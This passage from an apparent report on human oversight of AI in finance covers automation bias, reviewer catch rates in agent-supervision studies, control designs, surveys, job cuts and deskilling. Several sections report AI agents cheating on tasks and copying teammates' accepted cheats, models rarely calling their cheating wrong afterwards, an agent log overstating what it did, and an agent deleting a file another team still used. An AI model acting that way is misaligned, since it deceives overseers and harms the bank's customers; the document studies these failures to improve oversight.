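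Based on this research, Züger and colleagues added special case handling to the list of nine human roles and widened the existing resilience role. The bank allows staff who handle special cases to go around the system, so they are not tricking it. An experiment that lets people only "approve" or "refuse" would miss this option.

Interviewees' claims about their own importance need more caution. A credit-risk expert insisted that people make the final decisions, although advisers cannot decide clear cases; the two statements may describe different jobs. A financial researcher recalled a lender's representative saying that the bank would turn down even a consumer loan that looked good if the employee had a bad feeling about it. Most interviewees valued experience highly. But the officers in Zhejiang were experienced, and at least one was very confident, and Chen and colleagues estimate that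 they reduced the profit on more than two in five loans. An adviser is likely to remember the family whose mortgage he rescued, but he may never learn that a customer he rejected because of a bad feeling repaid another bank in full.

### Bored reviewers

*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade publication American Banker, reports that bank leaders and industry observers were starting to worry about "glazed-eyed workers" who miss an AI's mistakes because it is right most of the time. Dell'Acqua's model predicts this automation bias when an AI gets better.

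The concern extends to senior staff. In *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*, Campbell (2026) describes warnings from bank leaders and academics that AI can reinforce bad decisions and make people think more alike. In American Banker's *Experts warn banks about the dangers of overreliance on AI*, Trevor Barran, who runs a company that connects smaller businesses with specialty lenders, says he sometimes hears executives justify a strategy by saying that a chatbot suggested it. An executive who sets credit limits this way weakens human command over the AI, and a lower-level reviewer can do little about it.

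These are opinions, and no count of missed errors supports them. The records from Zhejiang may not contradict them, even though the officers there approved thousands of loans that the AI would have refused. Their work may have kept them alert because, unlike someone who clears fraud alerts all day, they talked to every applicant and had to write down their reasons.

But those records cover only approved loans. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their estimate of added value, because an officer who agrees with a refusal neither adds nor removes profit. That is reasonable for measuring profit, but leaving out refusals hides the kind of failure the bankers describe. If an officer had stopped listening in the afternoon and accepted every refusal the AI recommended, none of those applicants would appear in the data.

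## Studies of people supervising AI agents

The loan officers in Zhejiang had one recommendation to accept or change and half an hour to question the borrower, whereas a person supervising an AI agent has to check a series of actions that the agent may already have completed. For example, an agent that opens accounts for business customers might collect a company's documents, list its owners, check their names against sanctions lists, assign a risk rating and open the account. If the agent missed an owner when listing them, it could do everything else correctly and still open an account for a company that a sanctioned person owns, and the file would show a sanctions check with no matches.

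The supervisor can check the plan beforehand, the result afterwards, or the record of each step. In this case, the agent makes its mistake while carrying out a sound plan, and the result looks fine. The mistake appears only in the record, which may run to dozens of screenshots.

Small error rates also compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*^*n*. An agent that is 99% accurate per step gets about 82% of 20-step cases entirely right, and one that is 99.9% accurate gets about 98%. An agent that notices and repairs some of its own mistakes will do better.

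Some mistakes are also hard to reverse. A bank can correct a risk rating the next morning, but it may never recover a payment to the wrong account. In 2012, a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). Knight's software was much simpler than today's agents, but it too acted faster than anyone could step in.

### Approving every action

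Suppose a bank's agents take 10,000 actions a day and a person spends five minutes approving each one. The approvals would take about 833 hours a day, or about 119 reviewers each working seven hours without a break. Any action that an employee could have done by hand in under five minutes would now take more staff time than it did before the bank had agents.

The bank could tell 40 people to do the work of 119, but each would then have about 100 seconds per action. This is one reason some supervisors doubt that firms should rely on checking each output. Deloitte, which advises banks on AI, also thinks a human in the loop may be insufficient or even counterproductive for agents.

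### Finding mistakes in an agent's work

Even five minutes may not be enough to find an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find them using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser for its user. Magentic-UI displays its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each of the paper's three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

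In the first study, participants used an agent to run three errands at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Among completed attempts, person and agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the basket. The participant read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two.

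The second study tried three shorter displays. Participants judged whether the agent's answers on finished tasks were correct. They caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy plus a list of the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

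The reasons participants gave are probably more useful than the percentages. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reviewer of the account-opening agent could say the same, since a careful employee would also list the owners and then check their names.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new display and compared it with one based on Magentic-UI's original. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

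| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The catch rate was 54% with either display. The new display seemed to help people find errors faster, though that could be chance. It also made them more confident when they missed an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to this overconfidence, because the display ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as complete, even if it wasn't. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed mistakes elsewhere.

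These figures are imprecise because they rest on 12 people and 11 missed errors per display. The questions were also about everyday matters, and a bank's reviewers would know their subject better. But the participants knew that their whole job was to judge the answers, and half the answers were wrong. A reviewer who sees one wrong action in a hundred has much less reason to stay alert.

If 1% of the 10,000 daily actions were mistakes and the 119 reviewers also caught 54% of those, they would stop 54 mistakes a day and miss 46. The bank would use about 15 hours of staff time for each mistake stopped.

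### Whether supervising wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents makes people worse at it over time. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them, and people must repeatedly give it permission to continue. They stop paying attention to what they approve. They also get out of practice and lose track of what is going on, so they are badly prepared for a rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation".

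They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer counts each approval as a success and trains the agent on it, the agent learns from a tired reviewer's approvals to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make the next review more superficial.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that relies on other people's research, and the feedback loop it describes is a hypothesis. The evidence for automation bias, and for people losing awareness when they only monitor a machine, is strong and goes back decades. The evidence on agents themselves is newer and thinner. It includes programmers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise coding agents, and a study of experienced developers supervising them, some of whom treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. The paper also cites measurements of reduced brain connectivity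 in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from checking payments.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. Only a study that followed the same reviewers for months could settle how much skill they lose.

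A bank need not wait for evidence that reviewers lose skill over time before changing its process. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies missed nearly half of the wrong answers within their first hour, too soon for their skills to have faded. Rotating and training reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might keep them from getting worse, but they would still miss many wrong answers from the start.

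### Controls that need fewer people

A bank can be more selective about what its reviewers check. The table shows the staffing arithmetic for the same 10,000 actions, assuming 500 cases of 20 actions each, 15 minutes to review a finished case, and 5% of actions that are irreversible.

| What people review | Reviews per day | Hours | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 833 | 119 |
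| Every finished case | 500 | 125 | 18 |
| Every irreversible action | 500 | 42 | 6 |
| A tenth of finished cases | 50 | 12.5 | 2 |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several of these controls but tested none of them, so most of the evidence is indirect.

Limits on amounts and permissions take no review time. A bank might let an agent read customer files but not delete them, and make payments of up to €500 each to known suppliers. These limits don't prevent mistakes that stay within them. An agent could send 400 wrong payments of €450 each, or €180,000 in total, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total. TechRound describes payment trials in which customers set the limits and the agent completes the purchase. Such trials can show that limits are practical, but measuring how many wrong payments they prevent would require comparing payments made with and without limits.

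Banks and insurers often start an AI agent on a narrow group of simple cases and widen the group as the agent proves accurate, Maik Taro Wehmeyer told Mills (*Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, 2026). Wehmeyer's company, Taktile, sells software for financial decisions. He warned that managers can easily watch the share of cases handled without a person, but that this share can rise while the system approves bad loans.

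**Approval only for irreversible actions** means that a person reviews the payment but not the agent's earlier steps, so the reviewer can miss an earlier mistake. If the agent copied the wrong account number from an invoice in step three, the payment request in step 20 will look normal unless it comes with the invoice. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. A bank that required approval only for payments would not have stopped such a deletion.

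Magentic-UI has this control, and several participants in the first study wanted to suggest an alternative when Magentic-UI asked for approval, instead of only accepting or refusing. The study did not measure how many mistakes the approval requests prevented. Weak evidence suggests that the most serious incidents are a small share of the total. In Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified complaints about agents, a language model rated 3.4% of the incidents as irreversible or critical. The complaints aren't specific to finance, and people rarely post about an agent that worked.

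**Sampling afterwards** is better at finding repeated mistakes than single ones. Suppose reviewers read a tenth of the finished cases and catch 54% of the mistakes in them. They have about a 5% chance of finding a mistake that occurs once. If the agent repeats the same mistake in 50 cases, they have about a 94% chance of finding it at least once. By then the agent has finished all 50 cases, which is acceptable for risk ratings but not for payments abroad. These chances are calculated, and neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested sampling.

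**Automatic alerts** can cover every action. A fixed rule might flag a payment ten times larger than the customer's usual one, or a second AI system might review the first one's work. Alerts miss mistakes that look normal. Wehmeyer thinks the industry should worry most about an agent that "gets something wrong in a way that looks right".

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

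The cheating also carried over to new work. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A bank with many agents therefore can't just reject a piece of work. It should also find out which other agents saw it, and probably remove it from any record they share.

A stop control lets a person halt the whole system, but only after they notice a problem. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a supervisor who hesitated for five minutes would have cost the firm almost $50 million. An automatic stop is quicker. Stopping an agent mid-case also leaves unfinished work that staff must complete by hand, such as an open account with no risk rating. None of these studies measured whether supervisors use the stop control in time.

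Each control misses different mistakes, so a sensible bank would combine them. For the account-opening agent, it could limit what the agent may change, have a person approve each account with the ownership documents attached, and check a sample of the finished files for repeated mistakes.

### How widely agents differ

How many mistakes these controls have to catch depends heavily on which model the agent uses. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published test results for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

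| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these rates applied to 10,000 tasks at a bank, the first model would cheat on 80 and the last on 6,280. The scenarios aren't bank work, so the real numbers could be very different, but a gap this large probably wouldn't disappear. The three Google models also differ greatly from one another. A bank that approves a supplier once and then accepts every new or cheaper model from it could end up with much more cheating.

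Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak check. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task or against the rules. It found cheating in all five models it tested for hacking ability. When it asked the models about this behaviour afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

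### Agents at named banks

Goldman Sachs spent six months working with Anthropic engineers to develop agents that account for trades and vet and onboard clients. Marco Argenti, the bank's chief information officer, said the work was "in the early stages" and called the agent a "digital co-worker", according to OODA Loop. These jobs have traditionally relied on large teams to review documents, reconcile records and check compliance, according to AI News (2026).

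American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reports that the bank combines the agents with rule-based systems and human oversight, for work that involves many exceptions. In the bank's tests, the agents reduced the time these tasks took. "Human oversight" could mean that an accountant approves every entry or sees only the exceptions. Approving every entry would need a workforce like the 119 reviewers, while seeing only the exceptions would need perhaps a handful, so an outsider can learn very little from the phrase alone about what staff still decide.

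Other banks leave more decisions to people. Finadium's *Evident*, which summarises a brief by the research firm Evident, reports that BNY and Capital One keep humans in the loop "at every turn" even in the tools they call agentic. Evident thinks banks have promised more from agents than they have delivered. JPMorganChase gives employees language models for finding information and analysing data, and Bank of America's Erica assistant answers employees' questions about technology and human resources. Employees decide what to do with the results, so these tools are closer to a search engine than to the account-opening agent.

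Banks' claims about AI adoption are hard to compare, partly because banks don't agree on what counts as an agent. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to take these claims "with a pinch of salt" for this reason, and because banks have no good way to measure the return.

Bankers seem most reluctant to let AI agents handle payments. Cécile De Sousa, the chief operating officer for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis, told TechRound that she considers payments a bank's most critical function. She finds it hard to imagine relying completely on agents for them, or even supervising "an army of agents". Her caution makes sense, because someone checking a sample of yesterday's payments may find a mistake only after the money has gone.

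## Surveys and employment data on human roles

Individual banks rarely explain what they mean by human oversight, but surveys can at least collect many banks' answers to the same question. Financial firms recently answered questions about their use of AI in a large international survey and two smaller ones, from the UK and Germany, and the results give some idea of who stays in control. Employment data help show whether the people in these roles are keeping their jobs.

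### How much autonomy firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is its fourth AI survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial conduct regulator. Some 86% of firms used AI, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), citing the Financial Times, adds in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within a year.

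About 100 regulated firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms. The answers are the firms' own descriptions of their practices. Even if the firms were a random sample, the true share could be from under 1% to about 7%.

The 2024 survey of 118 firms also produced a figure of 2%, but The Stack reports that this was the share of AI use cases, rather than firms, that involved fully autonomous decisions. A further 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, and about a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. A bank with 100 uses of AI, two of them fully autonomous, adds very little to a count of use cases but may add a whole firm to a count of firms, so the two figures can't show that autonomy has stayed the same. Neither figure measures the number of decisions, and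 one autonomous fraud filter may make more decisions in a day than all of a bank's other systems together.

Survey results depend on who answers as well as on the questions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI. A UK government survey from early 2025 put the share at 21%, according to the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026). The government survey covered real estate as well as finance, and it may also have included more small firms, which adopt AI much less often than large ones.

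The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers far more countries. Between October 2025 and January 2026, 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies), 149 traditional institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators filled in an online questionnaire. Respondents included senior managers and technology leads. They took part voluntarily, so firms keen on AI were probably more likely to reply. Of the financial firms, 37% had fewer than 50 employees. About half of the firms (52%) were using agents, though more than half of those were still running pilots.

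The Cambridge researchers asked the vendors about levels of autonomy, and 143 of them gave the most advanced level their products allow:

| Level of autonomy | Share of vendors |
|---|---|
| AI recommends, human decides | 21% |
| AI acts, human approves | 29% |
| AI acts, human can intervene | 26% |
| Fully autonomous | 24% |

The first two levels both keep a human in the loop, so half of the vendors sell a product that can act without approval. The share was 60% among the 60 vendors that build only for finance and 44% among the more general ones. The Cambridge Centre suggests that specialised products contain enough regulatory rules to be trusted with repetitive tasks such as sorting alerts.

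These figures describe the maximum autonomy a product allows. A vendor counts as fully autonomous if its software can run unattended, even if every bank that buys it requires approvals. The 24% is therefore compatible with the 2% in the UK, but the two figures are not interchangeable.

*Finanzinstitute setzen bei Agentic AI auf menschliche Kontrolle* (IT Finanzmagazin, 2026) reports on a German study in which the Handelsblatt Research Institute polled 159 decision-makers in banking and insurance for SPS, a Swiss technology company. AI agents were most common in advice to retail customers (38%), business with corporate clients (32%) and IT (31%). Only 16% of respondents reported using them for compliance. The article's main message is that critical decisions should stay with people. This is the opinion of experts interviewed for the study, and the poll did not measure whether respondents'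 firms keep those decisions with people.

One interviewee, the head of a small cooperative bank, said that credit decisions must stay with the banks. He was talking about outsourcing, though, and a bank could automate all of its credit decisions in-house. In the same study, 68% of respondents thought outsourcing partners could help firms introduce agents faster and more safely. The study's sponsor sells such services and so has an interest in this result.

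### Why a claim of oversight says little about its quality

A survey question about whether a person approves everything an agent does covers at most one of the five conditions for meaningful oversight, namely authority. Two banks could both truthfully answer yes even if a reviewer at one handles 20 cases a day, opens the original documents and later learns how the cases turned out, while a reviewer at the other handles 300 a day and sees only the agent's summary.

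In 2024, 84% of UK financial firms said they had an accountable person for their AI framework, and more than half had nine or more governance measures, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). Yet Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI only partly understood it. Many firms must therefore have had an accountable person for AI that the firm only partly understood. Most firms also named three or more accountable people or bodies, which makes it less clear who would have to act when something went wrong.

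The problem persisted in 2026. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, 凤凰网 reports. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. A reviewer at such a firm may have the authority to override the system even though no one can tell her where it tends to fail.

In the Cambridge survey, the share of financial firms that report using explainability tools depends on how the question is worded. Of 340 firms, 170 (50%) said they used methods to explain their AI models, but only 79 of 352 (22%) reported using "explainable AI" when asked about technologies. Perhaps some firms regard a supplier's list of reasons as an explanation method but not as a technology of their own.

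The survey's best-known finding on oversight has a similar weakness. Some 55% of firms and 42% of regulators chose "loss of human oversight & collective forgetting" as a leading risk. That option combines the fear that people will lose control of the AI with the fear that an organisation will forget how to do the work by hand, which it would need to know in a crisis. A bank might worry about only one of these, so the 55% is not the share of firms that doubt their own oversight.

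People in the industry can be franker in conversation than in a questionnaire. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that industry participants told the Bank of England in February 2026 that the human-in-the-loop model was breaking down. Nils Abels, a board member of the Hamburger Volksbank, described automation bias to the German researchers. He thinks the biggest risk is trusting the technology too quickly, because after several good experiences, employees easily assume that its results are generally right.

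These are only opinions, but bankers have little reason to exaggerate the weakness of their own controls. None of the published survey results mentioned here includes a catch rate or the number of cases per reviewer, so they can't show whether the bankers are right.

### Job cuts and the reasons given for them

Firms announce job cuts with exact numbers and vague reasons. The following examples come from three banks and a consulting firm:

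| Firm | Job cuts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Barclays | About 5,000 by the end of 2026, of which 1,000 had been made by October | More productive staff through AI, modernised systems, savings |
| Citigroup | 20,000 by the end of 2026, announced in January 2024 | A reorganisation of the whole bank |
| DBS, Singapore | About 4,000 temporary and contract jobs over three years, announced in February 2025 | AI takes over tasks, and contracts end without renewal |
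| Accenture | Workforce down from about 791,000 to 779,000 in the three months to August 2025 | A restructuring that included staff it could not retrain for AI work |

DBS linked its job cuts to AI most clearly, and those cuts did not affect permanent staff. Citigroup decided on its cuts before banks had much practical experience with generative AI. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, has since said that AI will make some roles unnecessary (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna varnar*), so some of the later cuts may have more than one cause.

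At Barclays, it is hard to separate AI's effect on job cuts from that of other changes. Cameron (2026), in *AI is coming for bankers*, reports that the cuts amount to around 5% of the workforce and that 60% of them fall on support functions. Executives said this meant "fewer developers as AI makes our people more productive". But the chief executive also pointed to years of investment in modernising the bank's systems and called AI "the icing on the cake", according to IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026). This suggests that much of the saving would have come without AI. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 5,000 job cuts were due to AI, and the bank may not know either.

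Unlike cutting loan officers, cutting developers removes no reviewer from any customer's case, but it may still affect oversight by leaving fewer people who know how the bank's rules work and can change them.

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts. By September, employers had cited AI for 21% of the job cuts announced in 2026, more than any other reason, Cameron reports. This figure covers the whole economy, not finance specifically. It also depends on employers' honesty. A company that expanded too fast will look better to investors if it blames AI, and one that fears a dispute with its staff may call the cuts "simplification" instead.

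Bank leaders disagree about how AI should affect jobs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon has said AI will "eliminate jobs". Standard Chartered's Bill Winters spoke of replacing lower-value human capital with investment, and Norman's *From mild to wild* (2026) describes his bank's planned cuts as sweeping. Such remarks have left bank employees uneasy, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Workers Feel Unmoored as CEOs Talk AI-Related Cuts* (2026). Accenture, by contrast, argues that AI could help banks grow, Colliander writes, though it earns money from helping them introduce it. Kristin Milchanowski, chief AI and data officer of the Canadian bank BMO, calls AI-related layoffs "lazy" in Crosman's *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs* (2026).

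Across the wider industry, the reported effect of AI on jobs has been small so far. Of the 321 firms that answered the Cambridge survey's question about the past three years, 13% said AI had led to a net loss of jobs, 13% said it had led to a net gain, 44% saw minimal change, and 30% were unsure. The Cambridge Centre concludes that 74% had seen no significant gains or losses, but this figure wrongly counts the unsure firms as having reported no significant change.

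More firms expect job losses in future. About a quarter (24%) think the financial sector will have fewer jobs by 2030, and another quarter expect large-scale retraining without big net losses. Only 10% expect the sector to have more jobs, yet 36% expect their own organisation to have more. Some of them may be right, since the survey includes many young fintechs that could grow at the expense of older banks. Others are probably too optimistic, so an employer's forecast of its own job growth is weak evidence for its employees.

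### Fewer openings for young people

A firm can reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave, but counts of announced layoffs don't include hiring freezes or cuts. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. In consulting and accounting, Business Insider reported in August 2025 that PwC planned to cut its US graduate hiring by about a third over three years, partly because of technological change.

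This section uses three data sets from 2026, none of them specific to finance or consulting. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs, and some of it could come from faster employment growth among their peers.

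In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France similarly found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others. But it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that the number of call centre workers worldwide is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. Many banks run or hire call centres, but Revelio's figure also covers airlines, shops and phone companies.

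The American study finds a gap in young people's employment, the French one finds a change in hiring without a fall in headcount, and Revelio finds that a whole occupation is shrinking. Timing may explain part of the disagreement. If a bank with 10,000 employees loses 800 in a year and hires 600 instead of the usual 800, its headcount falls by 2%, which could look like an ordinary bad year. But graduates applying to the bank have a quarter fewer openings. The change would show up immediately in a study of hiring but might take several years to show up in a study of headcount.

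The countries and occupations also differ. French employers may find it harder to dismiss permanent staff, so they would adjust by hiring less. Call centres have high turnover and handle many similar conversations, so they can shrink quickly once a chatbot handles the simpler ones.

None of this proves that AI caused the changes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing also discourages hiring. Comparing exposed with less exposed jobs removes the effect of rates that is common to all jobs, but not any additional effect on exposed occupations, which there might be in software or mortgage lending. The evidence that young people are affected first is fairly consistent, but how much of the change is due to AI is still uncertain, and the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for junior analysts at a bank.

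### Who will train the next reviewers

The loss of junior jobs matters for oversight because reviewers usually learn to judge a case by doing simpler ones. A junior credit analyst copies figures from hundreds of company accounts into a spreadsheet. The work is dull, but it teaches her to notice when a company's inventory is growing faster than its sales, and to ask why. After some years she can glance at a draft memo and see that something is missing. If an agent extracts the figures and writes the memo instead, the bank still needs reviewers with that judgment, but its junior analysts no longer do the work that develops it.

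An invented example shows why a bank might notice this too late:

1. A bank needs 20 senior credit reviewers, and two of them leave each year.
2. One trainee in four stays and becomes a senior reviewer after five years, so the bank needs eight trainees a year.
3. AI takes over most of the junior work, and the bank hires four trainees a year.
4. For five years nothing seems wrong, because people hired earlier still fill the senior posts.
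5. From the sixth year, one new reviewer replaces every two who leave. By the end of the tenth, the bank has 15 reviewers instead of 20.

The savings begin in the first year, but the shortage begins in the sixth, when a different manager may be in charge. Each bank also has a reason to let others do the training, since a trained analyst can leave for a competitor. The lender in Zhejiang brought back human decisions by hiring experienced officers from other institutions, which works only while those institutions still train them.

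If AI keeps improving, the bank may need fewer reviewers in ten years, and four trainees a year could turn out to be the right number. But it has to decide now, and a mistake takes at least five years to correct. Junior work was also never an ideal education, since someone who spends two years formatting slides in a consulting firm learns mostly how to format slides.

A firm could therefore replace the lost practice with something better. Trainees might decide a sample of past loans without AI, then compare their decisions with the outcomes. At half an hour each, 500 loans a year would take a trainee 250 hours, about a seventh of her working time. She would get quicker feedback than junior analysts did, though she would not learn to question a borrower on the phone. Letting AI do the work and hoping she learns from it looks less promising, because the BCG consultants who used ChatGPT for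 data science gained no lasting skill from it.

### Evidence of lost skills

Skills that people already have can fade too. The most relevant evidence comes from *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of an accounting firm whose software had automated fixed-asset management, such as calculating how buildings and machines lose value. When the firm stopped using the software, it became clear that its accountants had lost much of their grasp of the task.

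According to the researchers, the accountants' reliance on the software and their complacency reinforced each other. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to keep up their own knowledge and checked its results less carefully, which made them depend on it more. Because the work still got done, nothing forced the staff or their managers to notice. This is a single case, and the software was much simpler than a language model, but it illustrates a danger that an annual review of staff performance would probably miss, because an accountant looks as competent as ever while the software gets everything right.

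Medicine has better data on deskilling. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes, such as a different mix of patients, may explain part of the fall. The doctors were experienced, which suggests that long practice gives only limited protection against losing skill.

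Finding a growth on a screen is a visual skill, and there is no comparable measurement of skill loss among loan officers or consultants. They may lose their judgment more slowly, or just as fast without anyone noticing, since a bad loan takes years to default. The Cambridge survey's responses about "collective forgetting" are evidence that many firms see this risk, but not that the forgetting has happened.

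### Retraining, agreements with unions and the right to a person

Whether firms should preserve jobs for their own sake is partly a question of values, but researchers can still study whether measures meant to preserve jobs work. Most of these measures have figures on how many people took part, but few have figures on what happened to those people afterwards.

Retraining is the most popular response. The UK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* recommends significant upskilling and reskilling for finance staff at all levels, including front-line employees, but has no results to report. Accenture had taught more than 550,000 employees the basics of generative AI by the time it let go of employees it could not retrain for the work it wanted. The number of people trained is therefore a poor measure of jobs preserved. A more useful measure would be how many retrained employees still worked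 for the firm two years later, and at what pay.

Firms may also underestimate the task of training staff in AI. Only 17% of firms in the Cambridge survey named AI training as a major obstacle, compared with 48% of regulators. Firms may train their staff better than regulators do, or they may have a lower standard for what counts as training, such as an hour-long online course.

Redeployment gives an employee a different job in the same firm. A bank that automates its payment checks could move the checkers to fraud investigations, where their knowledge of odd transactions is still useful. Outcomes are less encouraging without such a plan. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the call centre workers who moved on found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. A bank could use that as a benchmark, since a redeployment programme achieves very little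 if it leaves people worse off than this.

Unions can negotiate both measures in advance. In May 2024, European banking employers and the union federation UNI Europa Finance signed a joint declaration on AI and employment that supports staff training and human control over AI. The declaration is not a binding collective agreement, so its effect depends on what unions and banks agree in each country. A binding agreement could set notice periods, guarantee retraining before any dismissal or require a minimum number of junior posts. Unions can also object afterwards. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in 2025 after its union objected.

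Rules that guarantee human contact are meant to serve customers, but they also preserve some jobs. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from 19 June 2026, lets customers dealing with a chatbot or an automated adviser ask for a person before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. It is too early for good evidence on how many people use this right or whether it helps them.

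The number of jobs preserved by giving customers the option to speak to a person depends on how many use it. If 2% of a bank's 50,000 customers ask for a person each month and each conversation takes 20 minutes, the bank needs about 333 hours of staff time a month, or two to three full-time employees. If 20% ask, it needs more than 20 employees. The bank therefore has a financial incentive to make the option hard to find.

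A bank can count an adviser's job as preserved even if he only reads out the chatbot's answers. But he learns nothing about judging loans that way, so he will not be much use as a reviewer later.

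## Failures and reversals reported at banks and consulting firms

Firms rarely disclose how their staff check AI output, but after a public failure they sometimes have to. The most detailed record comes from Australia, where two government departments released their correspondence with the consulting firm Deloitte under freedom-of-information law.

### An invented quotation about Robodebt

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to check the IT system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who fail to meet their obligations. Deloitte charged A$440,000 and dated its final report 4 July 2025.

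On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked about references that seemed to be false. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, had alerted the media. Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford and an article by Carolyn Adams, none of which existed. Five days later the journalist had a worse example, a quotation Deloitte attributed to a judge in a leading court case on Robodebt, the automated debt system described earlier. Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that had no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name.

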